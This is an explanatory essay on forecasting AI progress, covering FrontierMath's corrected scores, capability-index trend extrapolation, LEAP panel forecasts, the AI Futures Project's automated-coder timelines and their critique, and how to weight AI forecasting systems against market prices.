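Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June 2026 revision, which followed an audit that found errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark. In the main set, which these forecasts concern, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. Model rankings stayed similar but scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87%.

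GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, shows the size of the rise most clearly because it ran on both versions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists its score on the corrected problems as 67%. No model had scored above 40.7% on the original problems by the end of December 2025. So about 26 of the 53 points between 40.7% and 94% came from fixing the benchmark, and the rest came from better models.

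Someone forecasting at the end of 2025 was predicting scores on the original problems. If the best model of September 2026 had the same ratio between its scores on the old and new versions as GPT-5.2, it would get about 57% on the old one. Another estimate starts from the 128 faulty problems out of 300. If no model could get credit for those, the highest possible score was 57%, and 94% of that is 54%. Both estimates fit a result from March 2026, when Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version.

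A question that counted only the original problems would therefore probably have resolved in the mid-50s. The lines from o3, at 57% and 60%, would have been nearly right, and the log-odds line from 2% would have been about 40 points too high.

If faulty problems keep the highest attainable score below 100%, a forecaster can use an S-curve that levels off at that score. The forecaster divides each score by the highest attainable score, extends the trend line in log odds, converts the result back to a fraction, and multiplies it by the highest attainable score.

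| Highest attainable score | Forecast from 2% | Forecast from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 60% |
| 90% | 87% | 59% |
| 57% | 57% | 51% |

She could not have known to use 57%. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%, although only 2% of problems had known uncorrected errors. It also found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. In hindsight, this was about the share of problems that had no errors, so errors may partly explain why the unsolved problems seemed difficult.

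The test settings are a smaller worry. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, all the models compared in June ran with Epoch AI's standard software at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has seen the problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53, but the second group is so small that the gap could easily be due to chance.

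### Borrowing a trend from other benchmarks

FrontierMath had only about a year of history at the end of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get a longer trend by combining many benchmarks. Their model says that the score of AI model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns log odds into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit above the difficulty and α_b is 2, the log odds are 2 and the score is 88%.

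Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on all the benchmarks, but enough had scores on overlapping sets to link old benchmarks to new ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

They found that the best models' capability had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. If capability keeps rising in a straight line, the log odds on each benchmark also rise in a straight line, by 0.55 × α_b a year. The score on a single benchmark still follows an S-curve, but the curve's speed is estimated from dozens of tests.

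The index can still compare models when scores on one benchmark get close to 0% or 100%, because other benchmarks still distinguish them. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable. Most models score near zero on these benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, 0.55 units is about 13 points. GPT-5 Pro scores 151 on the index and 56% on the corrected FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5.2 scores 155 and 67%. That is a gain of 0.47 in log odds for four index points, or about 0.12 per point. If the index rises by 15.5 points in 2026, the pace Cotra used in her January forecast, the FrontierMath score would reach 93% by the end of the year.

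This is very close to the actual 94%, but nobody could have made the calculation before the corrected scores came out in June, and two models give little basis for estimating a slope. The line fits Claude Opus 4.5, a third model from the same months, badly. It predicts 59% for that model's index of 152, but the model scored 34%. Claude models were weaker at mathematics than their general ability suggested, and a single capability number doesn't capture that difference. Ho and colleagues say that when a benchmark has enough scores of its own, extending those scores directly may be better.

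### The change of pace in 2024

The index method also needs a start date, because progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fit best when joined at April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that and 15.5 points a year afterward. With a rise of 8.3 points a year, the FrontierMath calculation gives 84% instead of 93%.

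To check how certain these estimates were, Epoch AI refitted the lines to repeated random samples of the data. The middle 90% of the results ran from 6 to 11 points a year for the slower pace and from 13 to 18 for the faster one. The date of the change was much less certain, ranging from March 2023 to August 2024.

Ho and colleagues found the same break, with capability rising 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. They also tested their method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. With a false positive rate that high, a detected acceleration is a reason to look further, as they say.

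Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best choice was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them.

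Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, points out that the faster trend in METR's measurements began around February or March 2024, while the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September. Several models released before it were already on the faster line.

### The case for a slowdown in early 2025

In March 2025, when Todd published an article on whether human-level AI might arrive by 2030, it was unclear which pace would continue, and there were good arguments for the older one. He writes that his forecasts were often halfway between the two.

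The faster trend was only about a year old and was based on a handful of models. Much of the rise came from reasoning models, and a new technique can give a single large gain without changing the later pace. Steinhardt had expected progress on MATH to slow after Minerva for a similar reason. The most recent progress also looked slow. By Epoch AI's later figures, the record index rose from 142.7 with o1 in December 2024 to 144.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, a pace of about seven points a year, slightly below the old trend.

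Growth in computing power might also slow, which Ho and colleagues mention as a threat to their extrapolation. Anyone unsure why progress had sped up had little reason to be confident that the cause would last.

However, METR's task lengths had begun growing faster at about the same time as the index, doubling every four months instead of every seven. This supports the faster trend, though less strongly because both measures depend heavily on programming. Ho and colleagues also found that a line fitted just before reasoning models appeared would have been slightly too low for the following year. They chose that date as the worst case for their method.

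The halfway forecast was good for 2025. The index record rose by 12.4 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, close to 11.9, the midpoint of 8.3 and 15.5. The forecast was too low for 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and the best score has since risen to 173. Recalculation moves old scores by a few points (GPT-5.2 has appeared at 152, 153 and 155), too little to bring 2026 back to the slower trend. Todd adds that he should also have given more weight to a further acceleration.

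### Todd and the LEAP panel

Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, sends panel members new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

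Panelists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and explain their reasoning. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. For most questions, Murphy and colleagues report the median panelist's median, but they also average the experts' full distributions (a linear pool). About half of the pool's variation comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

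| Measure | Todd | LEAP | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | mostly lower than Todd | 40.7% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 97% | experts 75%, public 50% | passed both LEAP medians by June 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | mostly lower than Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

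Todd's forecast of 32% was too low on either version of FrontierMath, since the record score on the original problems passed it a year early. But correcting the benchmark makes his error look larger than it was. On the original problems, which he was forecasting, the best models of September 2026 would probably have beaten his number by about 25 points, compared with 62 on the corrected version. The correction also distorts comparisons with the experts' forecast of 75% for 2030, a score that would have been impossible to reach if the faulty problems had stayed in the benchmark.

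Todd's account gives no such excuse for the forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. He forecast 23%, well above the average for the experts, the superforecasters and the public, but the record was already more than twice his figure a year before the deadline.

The last row of the table uses METR's measure of task length, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. LEAP asked about it between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and told panelists that the record was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). From that record, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies doubling about every seven months, and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies almost the same pace. Both forecasts match METR's older trend almost exactly, even though the trend apparently sped up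 two years earlier. Todd's 6 hours implies doubling about every four months, which is the newer trend.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster had expected a little more than one doubling in eight months, but one doubling took less than three weeks. Part of the problem was again an outdated starting figure. A forecast starting from 3.1 hours in late April would have reached about 7 hours by the end of the year, even at the slow pace of one doubling every seven months.

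Time horizons have no upper limit, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale never reaches a ceiling, as a percentage does at 100%. However, according to the environmental group Globaia, METR flags estimates above 16 hours as less reliable, and its estimate at a 50% success rate reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026.

Todd scored his own LEAP forecasts and counted three results inside his ranges and two misses, where his forecasts were much too low. He thinks his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, when he corrected his two mistakes about the log scale and the halfway trend. The 6-hour forecast is consistent with this, and in October he thought it was on track.

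### Two peaks instead of a midpoint

Averaging the two trends was sensible given the evidence in March 2025. But it was unclear whether the pace had changed for good, so one trend was probably about right and the other wrong. The forecast should therefore use a linear pool, which has a peak at each trend, rather than quantile averaging, which puts a single peak at the midpoint.

The index is a cleaner example than FrontierMath because nobody replaced the problems halfway through. Starting from o1's 142.7 in December 2024, the slower trend gives about 160 for the end of 2026 and the faster one about 174. Epoch AI estimated these slopes later, so a forecaster at the time would have had rougher ones. Suppose she gives each trend a 50% chance of being right and expects the actual score to typically land within 3 points of the right one.

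| | Midpoint forecast | Two-peaked mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 167 | 167 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 7.6 |
| Chance of 164 to 170 | 68% | 9% |
| Chance of 173 or more | 2% | 32% |

Under either the midpoint forecast or the mixture, 167 is the single number that minimizes expected squared error. But the probability of a score of at least 173, the current record, is 1 in 44 under the midpoint forecast and almost 1 in 3 under the mixture. Someone planning for fast progress would act very differently on those two probabilities.

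A mixture of the two trends is also easier to update than their midpoint. Suppose the index rises by 7 points in the next six months, when the faster trend implied a rise of 7.75 points and the slower one 4.15. If scores typically scatter by 1.5 points around the trend, this result is about five times as likely under the faster trend, so the probability of the faster trend rises from 50% to about 84%. A forecaster who holds only the midpoint would see a result slightly above her forecast and might raise her forecast by a point or two.

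The two-peaked forecast can also go wrong, because it gives almost no probability to a partial slowdown, and progress in 2025 was near the middle when measured from o1. A third scenario of about 12 points a year would fill that gap, and a fourth could cover progress speeding up again, which Todd says he underrated. With weights of 30% on the slow trend, 20% on the middle, 35% on the fast one and 15% on a further acceleration to 20 points a year, the mean rises to about 170. These weights are guesses, but writing them down lets her change them when new scores arrive, which is hard with a single number placed halfway.

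## The AI Futures Project: combining models, judgement and other people's views

A forecaster can write down her assumptions and the weight she gives each trend, then have a computer calculate the date they imply. The AI Futures Project does this to forecast when AI will automate coding. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over a leading company's coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The forecast behind the scenario combined two models with input from several forecasters, and was then adjusted by judgment.

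### The April 2025 forecast

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder". With this system, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Their first method extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. At the time, the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks that take ten years of work, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Both started with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If that stayed constant, reaching Lifland's requirement would take 16 doublings and about 73 months, and reaching Jurkovic's would take 10 doublings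 and 45 months.

But they also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which would cut the waits to 37 and 29 months. They assumed that AI would speed up AI research in the meantime. Both got a median of 2027 from this method, although their requirements differed by a factor of 80.

The second method started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning tasks in AI Digest's survey. It then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and work without automatic feedback. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated this extra time. The median estimates add up to about 33 months of progress at the 2024 pace for Jurkovic, 42 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch.

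Listing the gaps separately shows where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch estimated that AI would take 18 months to learn to work without feedback, while Lifland estimated 6, which accounts for more than a third of the difference between their totals. Someone who trusts FutureSearch only on that gap can change just that number.

| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
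|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Final forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three final forecasts are later than the models' medians. Lifland's forecast of 2030 can't be a weighted average of his two models' medians, 2027 and 2028. He added time for mistakes and missing factors that he couldn't name. One reason for such adjustments, given in FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, is that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

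The adjustment may overlap with the second method, which already included an "other" gap for unknown difficulties. Lifland's median for that gap was 5.5 months and FutureSearch's was almost 15 months. A final adjustment should cover only what that gap leaves out.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. It criticised the accelerating curve for the length of tasks AI can do. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length around the end of 2028, even if AI starts from tasks that take a nanosecond.

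titotal also found that the simulations didn't use the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had entered their own date ranges instead. And very different curves fit METR's 11 data points about equally well, with dates for superhuman coding that ran from less than a year away to never. In titotal's view, nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or testing behind it.

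The critique also led to the discovery of a bug in how the code calculated AI's speedup of research. Suppose this speedup is a factor of 1.1 now and 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. The authors meant to interpolate the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole factor and got √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, so simulated progress sped up much too early.

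In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepts that fixing the bug moves the median about nine months later, and it paid titotal $500. With all the other corrections, Lifland's median from the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

But it defended the accelerating curve. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. If AI were starting from much shorter tasks, the authors would also assume a longer first doubling time, which would delay the date when the horizon becomes infinite. This is a good argument for some acceleration, but it only weakly supports the figure of 10% per doubling. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of different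 doublings by intuition, he got about 7% between hours and weeks and 30% between weeks and years.

The AI Futures Project replies to the broader complaint that people have to make choices that depend on the date anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that models plus intuition are better than intuition alone. That seems right as long as people know how much of the result is intuition.

Lifland's final adjustment made up for the bug's effect on his median. He had said 2030 in April, and the corrected models gave November 2029 and March 2030. But adjusting a model's final result can't correct how that result changes with new evidence. With the bug in place, a new measurement of how much AI helps with research would have moved the date by the wrong amount.

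The allowance for unknown errors should also shrink when people find some of those errors. Lifland instead moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033 by July 2025, partly because of the corrections. Some of that move was reasonable, since finding several mistakes is a reason to suspect more, but he may have counted some errors twice, once in the allowance and once in the corrections.

### The December 2025 model

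The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two methods with a single model. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, then allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's help with research, and each doubling of the time horizon being easier than the last. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

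The new model predicted that superhuman coders would arrive three to five years later than the old model did. In the comparison that gives five years, two of those years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is automated. Updated estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each add about a year. The AI Futures Project says better modeling changed its views more than new data did, so the old forecast had depended heavily on the model's structure.

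They also write that their overall views are "only partially based on the modelling we've done". Lifland moved the model's median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. He felt an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he suspected that the recent fast trend would slow, and he wanted to err on the side of caution.

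Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, adjusted probabilities instead of dates. That August, his model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would get roughly the same figures by giving a one-eighth weight to a scenario in which the model is wrong and an automated coder arrives after 2035. Readers can learn much more about a forecaster's worries from this kind of adjustment than from a two-year shift of the whole distribution.

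### Deferring on one input

The group's 2026 updates mostly changed inputs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's trend from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. If the trend is a plain exponential, the second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each.

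In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more ways to estimate when coding would be automated, based on company revenue and on uplift (how much AI speeds up coding). The simplest uplift calculation assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2 and a required uplift of 20. If the doubling time is T months, the wait is

T × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 4.25 × T months.

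His doubling time of five months gives 21 months from mid-August 2026, or May 2028.

Kokotajlo's own evidence pointed to faster growth. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, estimated uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The latest survey covered a model that was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had a sense that the doubling time was longer. Deferring to them moved the date from November 2027 to May 2028.

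He could instead have calculated a date from his own inputs and then moved that date toward his colleagues' date. Suppose their doubling time is 6.5 months, so that the five months he used is halfway between his own estimate and theirs, and suppose they agree with him about everything else.

| What he does | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his own doubling time | 14.9 | November 2027 |
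| Moves halfway on the doubling time | 21.2 | May 2028 |
| Moves halfway on the date | 21.2 | May 2028 |
| Moves halfway on both | 24.4 | August 2028 |
| Copies his colleagues | 27.6 | December 2028 |

Moving halfway to his colleagues on either the doubling time or the date gives the same result, because the wait here is proportional to the doubling time. Moving halfway on both takes him three-quarters of the way. In general, applying a weight w twice gives a total weight of 1 − (1 − w)². Their date is later only because they expect a longer doubling time, so the second move counts that opinion again.

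The results differ when people disagree about more than one input. If his colleagues also thought that present uplift was 1.5, their wait would be 5.25 doublings of 6.5 months, or 34 months. Moving halfway to their date would give 24.5 months, while moving halfway on the doubling time alone would still give 21.2 months. By deferring on the date, he would adopt part of their view of present uplift, even if he knew more about it than they did.

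Deferring on inputs therefore works better when other people know more about a particular quantity. Deferring on the output makes sense when they have reasons that the model has no input for, such as a colleague's worry about a data shortage. A forecaster who wants to do both should first recalculate the colleague's date using her own inputs, then move her forecast toward the result.

The effect of deference also depends on which input it changes. Each extra month of doubling time adds 4.25 months to Kokotajlo's wait, while raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds 3.5 months in total. The result also depends on whether doubling times or growth rates are averaged. Averaging doubling times of 3.5 and 6.5 months gives 5 months, while averaging the corresponding growth rates gives a doubling time of 4.55 months and a date almost two months earlier.

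Kokotajlo seems to have avoided deferring twice. His final median was November 2027, earlier than the simple calculation gave, because growth in uplift speeds up in the full model. He had moved the full model's date one month earlier, since progress had run at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and did not then adjust it toward his colleagues' views. But his model's output already depended on Lifland's opinion about the doubling time, so averaging his date with Lifland's median of January 2030 counts that opinion twice.

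Kokotajlo was also struck that uplift, revenue and METR's trend gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, because all three estimates run through the same model, with the same assumptions about computing power and research, and he chose the inputs for each. The team tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have leaned toward their existing views.

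### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues deferred much more heavily to METR on one input to their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

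Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The authors kept only the simulations that matched the speed-up. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

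Keeping only the matching simulations assumes that the model is right and just had the wrong inputs. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, and the matching simulations may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

They also can't check the input, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publishing the report. Several of the simpler extrapolations also rely on Anthropic's data, including its staff's estimates of their own speed-up. If those data are misleading, many of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

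In August 2026, Lifland and Halstead both made their forecasts later to allow for unknown problems with the model. If METR is right, these adjustments were in the wrong direction, because the model had underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. Adjusting for unknown errors helps only if the forecaster guesses their direction correctly, and Lifland's success in 2025 was little evidence about whether the next error would make the model's forecast too early or too late.

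### Epoch AI's weighted review of 2023

Epoch AI's 2023 literature review combined forecasts only after they were finished. It collected published forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, divided them into those based on models and those based on judgment, and weighted them by its authors' ratings. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also weight their three methods by judgment, but their shared model lets them trace a disagreement to a particular input. A review of finished forecasts can include very different ways of thinking, but it inherits all the assumptions behind each date.

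Since then, the forecasts themselves have changed a lot. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress originally gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI, and newer data on computing power and algorithms bring that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues report that the median in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. An equal average of the two older dates is 2050. With 2030 and 2047, it is between 2038 and 2039, which no weighting of the older dates could have produced. (The two forecasts define human-level AI differently, so the average is only an illustration.)

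The 2047 figure is also getting old. As of early 2026 it was still the latest from a large survey, but the researchers answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models came out.

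## AI forecasters and market prices: weights estimated from data

The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI's reviewers chose their weights by judgment. Developers of AI forecasting systems can calculate a weight from data instead, because their software can answer hundreds of questions a night.

One well-documented AI forecaster is the AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater described in November 2025. Alur and colleagues ran it on yes/no questions from prediction markets and calculated how much weight its forecasts should get when combined with the market price.

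### How the system makes a forecast

The system runs a language model, OpenAI's o3, ten separate times on each question. In each run, the model searches the news, reads the results, decides what to search for next, and ends with a probability. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better). The score without search is worse than answering 50% every time.

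A supervising agent then reads the ten explanations and looks for disagreements, such as different claims about how often similar events have happened. It runs its own searches to settle them, proposes a new probability, and rates its confidence that the change is an improvement. The new probability replaces the mean of the ten runs only if that confidence is high. The last step extremizes the result by a factor of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

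The scores below are for 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.118 to 0.120 |
| An AI picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| An AI merges the ten runs directly | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Supervising agent | 0.1125 |
| Whole system, with the final correction | 0.1076 |
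| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

An AI that picked a favourite run did barely better than chance, and worse than one that merged the runs directly. Dropping the highest and lowest runs made no real difference to the mean. The supervising agent beat the mean, but it had looked up new facts, so its advantage didn't come from a better averaging rule. The final correction improved the score more than the supervisor did.

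Averaging more than ten runs would improve the score only slightly. The gap between the scores for one run and ten implies that single runs scatter by about seven percentage points around their average, and removing all of that scatter would bring the mean's score only to about 0.1135. That remainder comes from error that all the runs share and from the unpredictability of the events.

The system's lead over the superforecasters is small enough to be chance. Alur and colleagues found that the system stayed ahead even when they applied the correction to the superforecasters' median that worked best in hindsight. They checked this because the original comparison, which used the median without extremizing it, seems unfair.

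### Calculating the weight

Alur and colleagues used a regression to combine the system's forecast with the market price, which served as the crowd's forecast. The regression has one unknown, the weight on the crowd, w, and finds the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest Brier score over all the questions.

The calculation needs only three averages. Let A be the system's Brier score, M the market's, and D the mean squared difference between their forecasts. The combined forecast then scores

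(1 − w)A + wM − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are the weighted average of the two scores. The last term is the gain from combining, which grows with the disagreement between the forecasts. The score is lowest at

w = 1/2 + (A − M)/(2D),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. This is the counterpart of Bates and Granger's formula for yes/no questions, with measured scores in place of assumed error sizes. Anyone with a spreadsheet of resolved questions can use it. If a forecaster's Brier score is 0.15, the crowd's is 0.13, and they typically differ by 20 points, D is 0.04 and the weight on the crowd is 0.5 + 0.02/0.08 = 0.75.

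Alur and colleagues ran the regression on two sets of questions. To score the combination fairly, they left out each question in turn, calculated the weights from the others, and applied those weights to the question left out. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Liquid markets | ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,610 | 76 |
| System's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Price's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
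| Combination's Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the system | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Weight on the price | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |

(The weights on the liquid markets should add up to 1, so an interval that starts at 0.12 for the system should end at 0.88 for the price. One of the printed limits is probably wrong.)

### What the liquid markets show

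On the liquid markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but its estimated weight was still about a third. The interval for that weight excludes zero, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price lacked. The interval also narrowly excludes one half.

The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each with forecasts from five dates. The five forecasts for a market share one outcome, so they provide much less information than five separate questions would. The published interval seems to allow for this, because it is about as wide as 322 independent questions would give. Treating all 1,610 as independent would have given an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.41.

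The exact weight has little effect on the score. The published scores imply that the forecast and the price typically differed by about 21 points, which we can put into the formula to calculate the score for any other weight.

| Weight on the price | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 (price alone) | 0.111 |
| 0.88 | 0.108 |
| 0.67 (best) | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 |
| 0 (system alone) | 0.126 |

A plain average of the system's forecast and the market price would have captured about three-quarters of the improvement over the price alone, without a regression to estimate the weights, so giving the system some weight mattered much more than finding the right amount.

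More seriously, some of the system's searches may have found the answers. Alur and colleagues asked about past events and told the search tools to ignore anything published later, but web pages can change after their publication date. One search with a cutoff of July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025. They estimate that 1.65% of search results contained later information, and the system's score on ForecastBench barely changed even when they adjusted for this pessimistically.

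The fitted weight is more sensitive to leaks than the score is, because a leaked answer makes the system look right in cases where the market was wrong. If leaks had made 2% of the forecasts match the outcome, the system's proper weight would be about 0.30 instead of 0.33, and if they had done so for 10%, it would be about 0.11. In the live test, where no leak was possible, the system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111. This is reassuring, but 64 markets are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

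### When the forecast already contains the price

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, combining the system's forecasts with the market price made them worse. The interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58, so the data are compatible with Alur and colleagues' conclusion that the price adds nothing there, but also with giving it half the weight.

The system's instructions also apparently included the price already. In a separate comparison on these questions, including the price improved the system's score from 0.085 to 0.075, and the forecasts used in the regression had the score of 0.075. This improvement suggests that the price was useful, but if the instructions did include it, the weight of 0.14 would be the weight for adding it a second time.

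A language model doesn't always make good use of a market price. Without search, the model scored 0.103 on these questions when it was given the price, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the price.

Other models may do little more than copy the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to claims that AI has caught up with human forecasters, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Averaging such a forecast with the price is pointless because the two numbers are nearly the same. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its concern is fair. Anyone combining an AI forecast with a market price should keep the price out of the AI's instructions and block its access to prediction-market sites, as Alur and colleagues did in their live test.

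### Choosing forecasters before averaging them

In Metaculus's regular FutureEval tournaments, AI forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy.

| Team | Score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Ten best bots | −0.26 |
| All 274 bots | −12.08 |

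On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −12.08 means that the full team gave that outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals, for example 71% instead of 80%. For the ten best bots, the shortfall was about a quarter of one percent.

The small gap between the ten best bots and the professionals is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat better or somewhat worse. They have clearly improved since the second quarter of 2025, when the same comparison gave −20.03.

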